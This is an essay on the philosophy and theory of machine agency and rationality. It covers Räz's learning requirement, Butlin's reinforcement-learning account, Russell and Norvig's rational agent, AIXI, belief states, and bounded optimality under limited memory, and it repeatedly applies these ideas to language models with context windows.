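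Whether adaptation during training should count depends on the purpose of the question. Kenton and colleagues worry about AI systems that competently pursue dangerous goals, so it makes sense for them to include training. A policy that training has shaped to acquire money is dangerous whether or not it can still change. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, accordingly interpret agency as goal-directedness, which means acting as if trying to push the world in a particular direction. But training is a poor guide to whether the finished system responds to reasons. Evolution might have given us a different blink reflex if the dangers to the eye had been different, but this doesn't make a blink a decision. For rational agency, it seems better to look for adaptation by the system that is now acting.

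A language model can adapt in this way with its weights fixed. If it reads that a command which used to delete files now only archives them, it can choose another command. One could object that its policy has not changed, because the same function from text to output has received different text. But we could also describe a person who reads a notice on a broken lift as having always been disposed to take the stairs when such a notice is there. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they usually adapt when suitably informed, and it would be unfair to apply a stricter rule to the machine. The chess program is less clear. It would choose different moves if the rules changed, but informing it of the change means editing its code, and it is debatable whether that is telling it something or rebuilding it.

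How much a system must remember to pass this test depends on how it learns of the change. If it reads about the change just before acting, it needs only its current input. If it has to find out by trying things, like the mouse, it must keep the results at least until its next choice, and the context window is enough in either case.

### Learning and control

*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) sets a stronger requirement, that there is no agency without learning. Räz argues that an agent must control what it does, which means that the mechanism behind its actions must be its own. On this view, a mechanism that someone else installed belongs to the installer, and an agent can make a mechanism its own only by acquiring it through learning.

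Räz illustrates the argument with projective simulation, a learning model that the physicists Hans Briegel and Gemma De las Cuevas introduced in 2012. Its memory is a network of "clips", fragments of past or imagined experience. An input excites one clip, which excites another with some probability, and so on until the process reaches a clip that triggers an action. In the simplest version, the input clips connect directly to the action clips. The model plays a defender whose opponent shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the defender has to move the same way to block it. At the start, the defender doesn't know what the arrows mean. Every link between an arrow and a move has a weight *h* of 1, and the defender chooses a move with a probability equal to its link's share of the total weight for that arrow. After each round, the weights change by the rule

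h_new = h − γ(h − 1) + λ

where λ is 1 if the defender has just used that link and succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights drift back towards 1, which the designers describe as forgetting. If γ is 0, one success with the right-hand arrow raises the probability of the correct response from 1/2 to 2/3, and nine successes raise it to 10/11. When the attacker reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, the success rate of one well-trained defender fell from over 90 per cent to under 10 per cent, but it then learned the new meaning.

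The designers call the network an episodic memory, but the version that plays this game retains only the weights of its links and has no record of any particular round.

Räz compares this model with some that don't learn. A defender with the correct responses wired in wins from the first round, but the designers made all its choices for it. A purely random defender has no control either. Räz also rejects an improved wired model that tries one move, repeats it if it works and switches if it doesn't. This model's behaviour depends on its history, but Räz thinks the designers anticipated everything that could happen and supplied a response. For real learning, he says, interaction with the environment must be able to change the mechanism that produces the output.

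This line is hard to draw where Räz wants it. The designers of projective simulation wrote its learning rule, which fixes the probability of every move given what has happened so far. If being a fixed function of the past disqualifies the improved wired model, it should disqualify the learning model too. It would also be an odd reason to disqualify anything, since under a standard definition in AI, every agent is a function from everything it has observed to an action. Räz acknowledges that the designers control the structure and the learning rule, but replies that they can give the model more of this control, for example by letting it add new clips for categories such as "red" or "pointing left". This makes ownership a matter of degree, which seems right, but then the improved wired model has a little of it too.

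Copying raises another difficulty. Suppose someone makes an exact copy of the defender after its training. The copy will play exactly as the original would, but it did not acquire its mechanism by learning, since it has never played a round. People cannot be copied this way, but companies run many copies of the same trained weights every day. Räz could say that a copy inherits its original's history. The learning requirement would then demand only that the present system carry the effects of that history, which any trained weights do.

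Räz also makes a practical argument for learning. A program that stores a route to every possible target on a grid of *n* by *n* squares needs *n*² − 1 routes, and once walls can appear anywhere, the number of possible layouts grows exponentially. At some point, learning is the only feasible way to build a system that can handle them all. This is a good reason to build machines that learn, but it doesn't show that learning is part of what agency is.

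A language model with fixed weights could also play the defender, with the arrow, move and result from each earlier round in its context window. After the attacker reverses the arrows, the model can use the latest results to change its moves, which researchers call in-context learning. The model fails Räz's requirement if its mechanism is the weights alone, since they haven't changed, but meets it if the mechanism includes the context, which has changed through interaction with the environment. The second reading fits his reasons better. He objected that the designers of the improved wired model had foreseen the situation and told it what to do, but nobody wrote a rule about reversed arrows into the language model's weights. Without the record of earlier rounds, though, the language model could not learn the arrows' new meaning.

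### Which kinds of learning count

Learning isn't enough to make a system an agent. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has learned to do so, but it doesn't seem to be trying to bring anything about. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) points out that this program meets Fred Dretske's criteria, on which an agent is a system that has learned to produce its outputs selectively in response to its inputs. Butlin explains the program's lack of agency by how it was trained. In supervised learning, people showed it examples with the correct answers attached, and it learned to give a better answer to each individual photograph. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to how useful an output is for getting something later, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their next inputs to do well over a whole episode.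 Butlin concludes that these systems are agents and the products of supervised learning are not.

This matters for language models because their training mixes supervised and reinforcement learning. Predicting the next piece of a text resembles supervised learning, since the text supplies the correct answer. A model with only this training would not be an agent by Butlin's standard, even if it wrote convincing plans. Many developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks with several steps, such as repairing software, where an early action like running the tests helps only through what it reveals. The resulting model has the training history that Butlin's standard requires. It needs to keep the effects of that training in its weights and, during an episode, to have access to the results of its earlier outputs, which may be in its context window or in the state of the files.

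Butlin (2023) argues that systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead have a form of agency we might reasonably call acting for reasons. A chess program with a scoring rule written by programmers also searches ahead, but it didn't learn from rewards. This seems a weak reason to deny that it acts for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways as the essential property of an agent. The chess program would qualify under that definition, at least within the world of the board.

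Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, describes a system's agency as a profile with several dimensions: how far it is directed at goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it plans for the long term, and whether it acts for reasons. He argues that existing theories of agency each pick out something that matters, and that a profile allows finer comparisons than a yes or no. A thermostat affects its room directly but plans nothing, while the chess program plans well but affects only a game. The language model plans better than the thermostat and can affect the world more than the chess program, though it usually waits for someone to give it a task. Only long-term planning clearly requires a system to retain information over time. The drawback is that a profile sets no threshold for how much of each dimension is enough, so it can't by itself settle whether a system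 is an agent.

Some computer scientists include retention in the definition of agency. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a bare language model as a stateless engine that turns prompts into responses, and reserves agency for systems that run such a model in a persistent loop and accumulate information. But an agent seems to need this information only while the task lasts, as with the retention that Kant required. Foster also distinguishes executing a policy that a person wrote beforehand from generating one in response to a goal. This distinction explains well why a language model seems more of an agent than a thermostat.

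### Where the verdicts part

The accounts agree more about the language model than about the simpler machines, as the following table shows.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Language model with tools | Retention required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Borderline | Agent | Agent | None in the system |
| Causal sensitivity | Only together with its designers | Only if editing its rules counts as informing it | Agent, if it can find out about the change | Results of its trials, unless someone tells it |
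| Learning | No | No | Agent, if the text it works from is part of the mechanism | Effects of past experience |
| Reinforcement learning (Butlin 2022) | No | No | Agent, if rewards shaped it | Effects of training, and access to the results of its actions |

Several of these entries contain an "if", and Abel and colleagues think this is unavoidable. They start from a widely used account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that nobody can apply any of these conditions without making a further choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick is part of the person for some purposes and an object they are touching for others, so the boundary depends on the purpose. Whether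 a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model, as Kenton and colleagues also say of their own test. Whether it has a goal depends on what we count as meaningfully pursuing one, as in the example of the rock. A rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if we count any change of output as adaptation, but not if we count only a change in the rule.

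That last choice explains the disagreement about fixed weights. People who treat each new message as an input to an unchanging function will say that the language model never adapts, while those who count the text in the context window as part of the model's current state will say that it adapts all the time. Both descriptions are accurate, and no experiment on the model could show that either is wrong.

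Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish this. They show that different frames exist, and they admit that they have no formal proof even of their main claim. A train passenger's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but there is a right answer once we choose the platform or the carriage, and for most purposes one choice is more useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain, and the frame in which the rock has a goal is a bad one by that standard.

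The purpose of the judgment also narrows the choice of frame. Judging whether a system is rational means judging whether it responds well to the information it has, so the frame should count a response to new information as adaptation and include whatever carries that information to the next choice. For the language model repairing software, this includes at least the error messages in its context window. Whether it also includes a file of notes from last week is harder to decide. A thermostat responds to new information too, but only about the temperature. It has no way to register that its heater now cools the room, and this is a better reason for calling it a mere mechanism than its simplicity or its lack of a past.

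## Rational action as a function of everything observed

Once we accept that a system is an agent, we still have to say which of its actions are rational. The most widely used definition in AI comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. For each possible percept history, meaning everything the agent has observed so far, a rational agent selects the action expected to score highest on its performance measure, given that history and any knowledge its designers built in. The performance measure scores how things go in the world, for example by giving a point for every clean patch of floor.

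Russell and Norvig's main example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step it perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can suck up dirt, move left, move right or do nothing. One simple agent sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If it gets a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps, and clean squares stay clean, no agent has a higher expected score. But if it also loses a point for every move, it does badly, because it keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean.

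A better agent would stop once it knew that both squares were clean, so it needs to retain some information about what it has observed. If it starts on B and finds it clean, it should go and check A. If it starts on A, cleans it, moves to B and finds that clean too, it should stay where it is. Its latest percept is "on B, clean" in both cases, but the right action is different because the history is different.

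The definition concerns expected results, not actual ones, so Lois's choice was not irrational just because her fish turned out to be contaminated, which she could not have known. In Russell and Norvig's example, someone who steps into a busy road without looking does act irrationally, because looking first was an available action with a better expected result. Similarly, an agent with a file of notes can open it to get information, so it chooses badly if it starts work without reading notes that probably matter, even if everything it does afterwards makes sense given what it has seen.

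### The function and the program

Russell and Norvig distinguish an agent's function from its program. The agent function pairs every possible percept history with an action. The agent program is the code that produces those actions on a real machine. The program receives only the current percept, because the environment supplies nothing else. If its action should depend on earlier percepts, the program must have stored information about them.

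The definition of rationality applies to the function from observations to actions and sets no conditions on how the program stores information, so it covers systems that retain information differently from us. It is less useful for ruling systems out. Russell and Norvig accept that a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =", though they think this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. A thermostat could also meet the definition, given a suitable performance measure. We can therefore use the definition to judge the choices of something we already have reason to call an agent, but we need a separate test to decide what counts as an agent, such as whether the system adapts when its actions have different effects.

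The most direct way to write an agent program is to store the whole function as a table. The program adds each new percept to a list and looks up the action for that list. This works only for the smallest problems. With ten possible percepts and twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ full-length histories, and a computer that filled in a billion entries per second would take more than 3,000 years. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

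A short program can often compute the same function as a huge lookup table. The simple vacuum cleaner has four possible percepts, so a table covering 1,000 steps would have about 10⁶⁰² entries, but three short rules produce the same behaviour. Russell and Norvig compare this with the printed tables of square roots that engineers once used, which a five-line calculator program has replaced. They hope AI can do the same for intelligent behaviour in general.

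### An agent that uses the whole history

Russell and Norvig's definition relies on what an agent can expect, which depends on the knowledge it starts with. The vacuum cleaner's designers know the layout of its world and can build that knowledge in. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what the best agent would be if nobody knew anything about its environment except that a computer program could, in principle, simulate it. His answer is a mathematical model called AIXI.

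AIXI receives a reward as part of each percept and tries to collect as much as possible. It starts by considering every environment that a program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. As the history grows, it drops the environments that conflict with what it has seen. It then finds the policy that would earn the most reward on average across the remaining ones, and takes the first action in that policy. In a simplified version of the notation in *Quantum AIXI* (2025), AIXI chooses the policy π that maximises

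Σ w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h)

where h is the history of actions and percepts so far, and the sum runs over all the environments ν. V(π, ν, h) is the reward that the policy π would earn in environment ν from now on, on average. The weight w(ν | h) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)) multiplied by the probability that ν would have produced the percepts in h, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's starting weight. So if two environments have programs of 10 and 12 bits, the first starts with four times the weight of the second, but a single percept that the first rules out reduces its weight to zero.

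AIXI needs the full history because any detail might matter later. In one of the environments it considers, the reward at step 5,000 depends on the colour of the first light it observed. That environment may have very little weight, but AIXI cannot ignore it in advance.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a much weaker guarantee than those available for a system that only predicts, which limit how much the system will lose while it learns. According to the same work, no system that acts can have guarantees of that kind. One reason is that an action can permanently close off opportunities, as when an agent falls into a pit while finding out where the pits are.

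Nobody can build AIXI exactly. A computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's next action, but no program could determine in general when they had settled. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

### Replacing the record with a summary

An agent that already knows how its world works can keep much less than AIXI does. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, consider a robot that has a map of an office building but can't be sure where it is, because its wheels slip and some corridors look like corners. The robot can keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each state the world might now be in (here, each place the robot might be), instead of a list of everything it has done and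 seen.

After each action and observation, the robot updates its belief state by the rule

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

where b(s) is its old probability for state s, and b′(s′) is its new probability for state s′. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum over all the old states s gives the probability of having arrived in s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of making observation o on arriving there. Dividing by P(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

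For example, suppose a robot is in a row of four squares, and the goal is on the third. The other three look identical, and the robot thinks it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9, and otherwise it moves west. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. It then sees that it has not reached the goal.

The robot could be on square 2 if it started on square 1 and moved correctly, which has probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. It could be on square 4 if it was already there and pushed against the wall, which also has probability 0.3. It could be on square 1 if it slipped back from square 2 or slipped into the wall, which has probability of about 0.07. Dividing each by their total of about 0.67 gives 0.45 for square 2, 0.45 for square 4 and 0.10 for square 1. The robot can now discard its old belief state, because it needs only the new one for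 the next update.

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic for the past, meaning that once the robot has it, knowing more about earlier actions or observations would not help it work out where it is now. The best policy based on belief states therefore achieves as much reward, on average, as the best policy based on the complete history. So an agent can satisfy Russell and Norvig's definition of rational action, which refers to everything the agent has observed, even after discarding almost all of those observations.

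### Two doors

Another of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples shows how much an agent can discard. There is a tiger behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and when it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. At first, it gives each door a probability of 0.5. If it hears the tiger on the left, its probability for the left door rises to 0.85. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the probability becomes

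0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

If the second report conflicts with the first, the two cancel out and the probability goes back to 0.5.

In general, only the lead matters, meaning how many more reports have favoured one side than the other. The sequence left, left, right leaves the agent with the same probability as right, left, left, or as a single report of left. After twenty reports, there are more than a million possible histories but only 21 possible leads. An agent with perfect episodic memory of every growl, including when it heard each one, would choose no better than an agent that knew only the lead.

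Opening the right door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. After one report, opening the door that seems safer would lose 6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. Once one side leads by two reports, opening the other door would gain about 6.7 points on average. Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best long-run policy is to listen until one side has a lead of two and then open the other door. A program can follow this policy without calculating probabilities. It only has to track the lead, which has five possible values, from two on the left to two on the right. If the reports are right only 65 per cent of the time, the program should wait for a lead of five, so it needs more memory, enough to distinguish eleven values.

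A belief state is only as good as the model behind it. Suppose the agent finds out after twenty reports that its hearing was faulty for the first ten. If it kept a list, it can cross out those ten and count again, but if it kept only the lead, it can't separate the good reports from the bad. The result about sufficiency still holds, because a model that allowed for faulty hearing from the start would have included it among the possible states, and the belief state would have kept what was needed to correct for it. But designers can't list every fault in advance. Keeping a record guards against mistakes in the model, which is a practical reason to store more than the theory requires, though not a reason to store it as a person would.

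### One bit in a corridor

Whether an agent can be rational without retaining anything depends on its task. Russell and Norvig call an environment fully observable if the agent's sensors detect everything relevant to its choice, and there the agent doesn't need to keep track of anything. Their simple vacuum cleaner retains nothing and is still rational when its performance measure does not penalize movement. Under this definition, then, retention is not part of what makes an agent rational. An agent needs it only when its current percept leaves out something that its past percepts would supply.

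The T-maze, a standard test for AI systems, isolates the need for memory. The agent sees a cue indicating whether to turn left or right, walks down a long corridor in which every cell looks the same, and has to make the turn at the end. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching the correct side. An agent that sees only its present cell has to guess at the junction, so it averages 0.5 points at best. Excellent eyesight, a perfect map and unlimited computing power would not help. Choosing at random can help a forgetful agent in some other tasks, but here it gives the same 0.5 average as always turning left.

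With one stored bit, say 0 for left and 1 for right, the agent can succeed every time, however long the corridor is. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out the least memory that a system needs to reproduce an expert's behaviour in tasks like this. The system needs one bit all the way along the corridor, even though its action there is always to walk on, and none after the turn. The paper's robot tasks have the same pattern. In one, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. It needs two bits while it waits, one after it has grasped the object, and none once it has put the object down.

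These results also show that an agent may need less than a full belief state, because it only has to retain the differences in its past that call for different actions later. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, the object has one of up to 512 hidden masses. A belief state would track the mass, but the mass never changes what the expert chooses to do, so the agent doesn't need to remember it. The systems they trained stored almost nothing about it and still completed the task in 91 to 99 per cent of trials.

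The information can also be outside the agent. Li and colleagues set up a task in which a robot arm weighed an object, put it down, waited, and then had to act on the weight. They found that the arm had been setting heavier and lighter objects down in slightly different positions, so the weight could be inferred from the object's position. They had to change the set-up to make the task test memory.

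A system with room for one bit may not learn to use it. Li and colleagues trained eight copies of a system on corridors of different lengths. With their basic training method, all eight learned to keep the cue through five cells, but only three did so through forty. The definition requires the right action in a corridor of any length, so the other five did not meet it, though they had enough memory to do so.

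### Rereading instead of remembering

Ni and colleagues compared two ways of getting the cue to the end of the corridor. An LSTM stores a fixed number of values and updates them at each step. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can reprocess the whole sequence of past observations and actions each time it acts. The transformers solved corridors of up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTMs began to fail at around 250. Both had enough capacity for the one-bit cue, but the LSTM had to learn to preserve it through hundreds of updates, whereas the transformer only had to learn which earlier observation to use.

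A language model given a full transcript works the same way. Suppose it is solving the two-door problem through text. Before each choice, the software around it supplies every action and report so far, and the model computes its next output from these and its fixed weights. If someone deleted its cached results and sent the transcript again, the model would compute essentially the same probabilities for its next output. The transcript should include the model's own actions, because a model that picks its outputs partly at random can't always infer its past actions from the reports alone.

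In Russell and Norvig's terms, this system computes a function of the percept history, and it satisfies their definition if the function picks the best action. It doesn't have to recall past events as things it experienced, as humans do. It doesn't even need a running count of the reports, because it can count them again from the transcript each time. The transcript is still a form of retention, and an agent that lost it would have to guess at the junction again.

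An agent that carries only the lead and miscounts once may pass the error on to every later step, whereas an agent that rereads the original reports has another chance to count correctly. But having every report available does not guarantee that an agent will use them well. A model that gave too much weight to the last three of twenty reports would fail Russell and Norvig's definition because it reasoned badly, even though it had retained every report.

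Rereading also works only while the record fits in the context window. Ni and colleagues show that there is always an optimal policy among those that can see the whole episode, but not always among those with a shorter view. If the window holds the last 1,000 steps and the corridor is 1,500 steps long, the cue drops out of view before the junction, and the model can do no better than the agent that sees only its present cell. The model can solve this by going back to a summary. If it writes "turn left at the end" every few hundred steps, the instruction stays in the window and serves the same purpose as the stored bit. For the two doors, it could write "left leads by one". A long-running agent therefore has to decide what to write down, which an agent with room for the whole transcript can avoid.

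### A standard that machines cannot meet

The simple vacuum cleaner meets the definition when moving is free, and so does a program that counts to two in front of the doors. But the common objection that no physical system can meet the definition is right for most tasks that matter. AIXI is not computable, and even an agent that knows exactly how its world works may be unable to keep an exact belief state. A world with 100 separate yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, each with a probability to update. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller call this intractable for large problems, though they report that in many settings an agent can maintain an approximate belief state fairly close to the true one. Russell and Norvig themselves say that perfect rationality is usually unachievable in practice.

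An ideal that no system reaches is still useful for measuring how far a system falls short. In the corridor, comparing 0.5 with 1 shows exactly how much the agent loses by lacking one bit. The definition also allows for agents that make mistakes, as any definition should.

The definition is less helpful for agents that have lost information. Suppose an agent saw a test fail yesterday, but nothing stored the result. The failure is still part of its percept history, so the best action given that history is to fix the fault. The agent falls short if it does anything else, even though it can no longer access the result. We could avoid this by starting a new history with each session, but we would need a reason for choosing that starting point, and the definition doesn't give one.

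The definition also gives little guidance on how to use a memory that is too small. Suppose an agent faces a corridor with two junctions, where the correct turn earns 10 points at the first and 1 point at the second. It sees a cue for each junction at the start but can store only one bit. It averages 10.5 points if it keeps the first cue and guesses at the second junction, and 6 if it does the reverse. An agent with room for both cues would get 11, so neither choice counts as fully rational by Russell and Norvig's definition, although keeping the first cue is the best any agent with that memory could do. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by comparing a program only with others that the same machine could run.

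## Rationality for machines with limited memory

### Simon's objection to the ideal optimiser

From the 1940s onwards, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that no real decision maker could be the ideal optimiser of economic theory. To be sure of picking the best action, an agent would have to know every option, work out the consequences of each, and rank all the results consistently. People in firms and offices have too little time, information and computing power to do this for any sizeable decision. Simon called the way such agents choose "bounded rationality".

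His best-known alternative is satisficing, which means taking the first option one finds that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above £300,000. If no such offer comes for months, she lowers the figure, and if three come in the first week, she raises it. She doesn't have to imagine every possible buyer, and she can forget the offers she has turned down as long as she remembers her figure and roughly how the search is going.

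An economist could reply that the seller is still maximising if her costs include waiting and thinking. Simon himself described the full problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs". But working out how much to think also takes thought and can be harder than the original decision. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes many real choices, but point out that Simon's work did not produce a general account of how a limited agent ought to choose.

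### Searching only part of a memory

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, asked how rational a limited agent must be to have beliefs at all. He answered that it must draw some of the useful inferences from its beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies among them, but not all. He calls this minimal rationality. Perfect consistency is too much to ask of anyone. A computer that checked a billion rows of a truth table per second would need about 40 trillion years to test whether 100 beliefs involving 100 different simple statements can all be true together.

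Memory adds a further limit. In the psychological model Cherniak uses, short-term memory holds the six or so items a person is thinking about now. Long-term memory holds everything else, and a belief there has almost no effect until the person recalls it. A person can therefore fail to notice that two beliefs conflict, or together imply something important, if the two never come to mind at the same time.

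Cherniak's example is a man called Smith, who believes that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand has a flame. He has no wish to die, but he holds the match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith is thinking of the match as a source of light, and he fails to recall his belief about petrol because it belongs with what he knows about starting fires. This failure of recall is a better explanation than saying that he did not believe, at that moment, that the match had a flame, which would imply that people change their minds back and forth every time they overlook something they know.

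For the same reason, a rational person can hold beliefs that she knows cannot all be true. Suppose she says, "At least one of my beliefs is false." This guarantees that her beliefs are inconsistent, since they could all be true only if one of them were false. The statement would be absurd if she had only two other beliefs. Cherniak argues that it is reasonable for someone with a normal number of beliefs, because it is almost certainly true and a set that large very probably contains inconsistencies already.

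Cherniak also argues that the way an agent organises its memory affects how rational it can be. Searching all of a large memory takes too long, and searching a random part of it would rarely find the right belief. The agent therefore has to group beliefs that are likely to be relevant to one another and search one group at a time. If the groups are too large, the search is still too slow, but if they are too small, the agent misses too many connections, and in the extreme its beliefs become unrelated fragments. When Cherniak writes, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality," he means that an agent must miss some connections to find anything in time.

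The argument is meant to cover any creature with this two-part memory, and a language model with a large store of notes is a fair example. Suppose one note records that the team has moved its database to a new server, and another, in a folder about backups, records that a nightly job copies the old server. An agent that opens only the first note while planning the week's work will not realise that the new database has no backup. Cherniak observes that perfect retention would make the search harder, since there would be more to search. But the context window holds far more than six items, so an agent with few notes can load them all and avoid partial search.

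Cherniak holds beliefs in short-term memory to a stricter standard, which helps in diagnosing such failures. If both notes are in the context window and the agent still sees no problem when someone asks about backups, poor retrieval can't excuse the failure. But minimal rationality sets only a lower limit on reasoning, and a vague one, since it doesn't specify how many inferences are enough. Smith is above that limit, but this doesn't show that his memory works as well as a memory of that size could.

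### The best program for the machine

Bounded optimality answers that question for machines. Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent asks for the best action given everything the agent has observed. Russell and Subramanian ask instead for the best program, among those that a particular machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

M is the machine, with its speed and memory. L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and l is one of them. Running l on M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M), which maps each percept history to the machine's next action, which may be to do nothing if it is still computing. E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with its own probability. In each environment, the agent's actions lead to a history of the world, which the utility function U scores. V is the average of these scores, weighted by the environments' probabilities,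 and argmax selects the program with the highest V.

In the corridor with two junctions, for example, the program that keeps the first, more valuable cue is bounded optimal, because no other program on a one-bit machine does better.

The definition also identifies the best program when an agent has lost information about an earlier session, even if that information can't be recovered. Suppose the agent finds a note that reads "all tests passed", and such notes are right 90 per cent of the time. Running the tests again loses 1 point and always reveals a fault, while releasing faulty code loses 50. Trusting the note loses 5 points on average, so the best program runs the tests again. If such notes were right 99 per cent of the time, trusting them would lose only half a point on average, and the best program would release the code without running the tests again.

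Bounded optimality also avoids Simon's regress, because the agent doesn't have to calculate how much to calculate. A programmer or a training process, for example, has already chosen the program, and the machine just runs it. Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with two other standards. A program is "calculatively rational" if it would eventually return the right answer, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The other standard requires the agent to choose the best sequence of computations before each decision, but making that choice also takes computing time.

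In a small example of theirs, a machine has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points. A deadline falls at random within the next ten seconds, and the machine scores nothing if no rule has finished by then. The slowest rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 points on average. The 5-second rule finishes with probability 0.5 and averages 0.25, and no sequence of the three rules can beat that. The best program for this machine therefore does not use the rule that gives the most valuable answers. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest rule would average about 0.46 and the 5-second rule about 0.38, so the slowest rule would be the better choice.

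Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters and must finish each before the next arrives. With letters coming at about six a minute, the best sequence of quick and slow neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

A limit on memory can change how agents should treat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate. If players with unlimited memory know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they should defect in the last, since nothing follows it. They should then defect in the 99th, because the last round is already settled, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that near-complete cooperation is possible if the players have few enough memory states.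 In the simplest case, a player with fewer states than there are rounds cannot count up to the last one, so it can't plan to defect there.

Psychologists use a similar idea, resource-rational analysis, to explain human thinking. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the method in 2020. Researchers describe the problem a person faces and make assumptions about how much time and effort each mental operation takes. They then work out which strategy best balances the quality of the result against the time and effort required, and compare it with what people do. For example, people who estimate an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little. Stopping early may be sensible if each adjustment takes time, and the analysis predicts that people will adjust less when delays have worse consequences and more when mistakes do.

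An engineer who wants a bounded-optimal agent knows the machine and looks for the best program to run on it, whereas a psychologist doing resource-rational analysis observes behaviour, assumes it is close to the best possible under some set of limits, and infers those limits. The psychologist's inference is riskier, because almost any mistake looks sensible if one can invent a limit to explain it. The explanation is convincing only when there is separate evidence for the limit or when the explanation predicts something new.

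### What a few memory states can do

For one simple problem, Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out exactly what a limit on memory costs. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, and the two are equally likely at the start. An agent watches the tosses for as long as it likes and has to say which coin it is. Its memory can be in one of m states, and a fixed rule takes it from its present state and the latest toss to its next state. In the long run, the lowest error rate it can approach is

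1 / (1 + g^((m−1)/2))

where g is the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can have, divided by the smallest. Heads is 1.5 times as probable with the first coin as with the second, and tails is 0.67 times as probable, so g is 2.25. With two states, the error is 0.40, which is no better than judging by a single toss. It falls to 0.31 with three states, 0.165 with five and 0.04 with nine. By comparison, an agent that counted the heads in just 100 tosses would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time, while the three-state agent could watch a million tosses and still be wrong 31 per cent of the time.

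Hellman and Cover give simple rules that come as close to the limit as one likes. With three states, the agent can be in "heads", "unsure" or "tails". From "unsure", it moves to "heads" or "tails" according to the next toss. Once it is in "heads", each tail has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of sending it back to "unsure". It treats heads the same way when it is in "tails". This agent is wrong 30.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for one that returns to "unsure" after every contrary toss. It does better because it rarely leaves "heads" or "tails", and so spends very little time in "unsure", where it can only guess.

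The agent that listened for the tiger also had five states, and it was wrong 3 per cent of the time. If listening carried no penalty, an agent with the same memory and hearing could approach an error of 0.1 per cent by never fully committing to an answer.

The general formula allows for unequal starting odds. It implies that if one coin is more than about five times as likely as the other at the start, an agent with three states can do no better than to name that coin and ignore every toss, even if the tosses never end. Someone with a full record of the tosses should eventually change their mind if the evidence favored the other coin.

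Choosing at random can reduce the memory an agent needs. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that in some problems a random rule with two states is almost always right, while no deterministic rule with a million states does much better than guessing. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) qualified this by showing that, in any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory is. An agent with plenty of memory therefore loses little by being deterministic.

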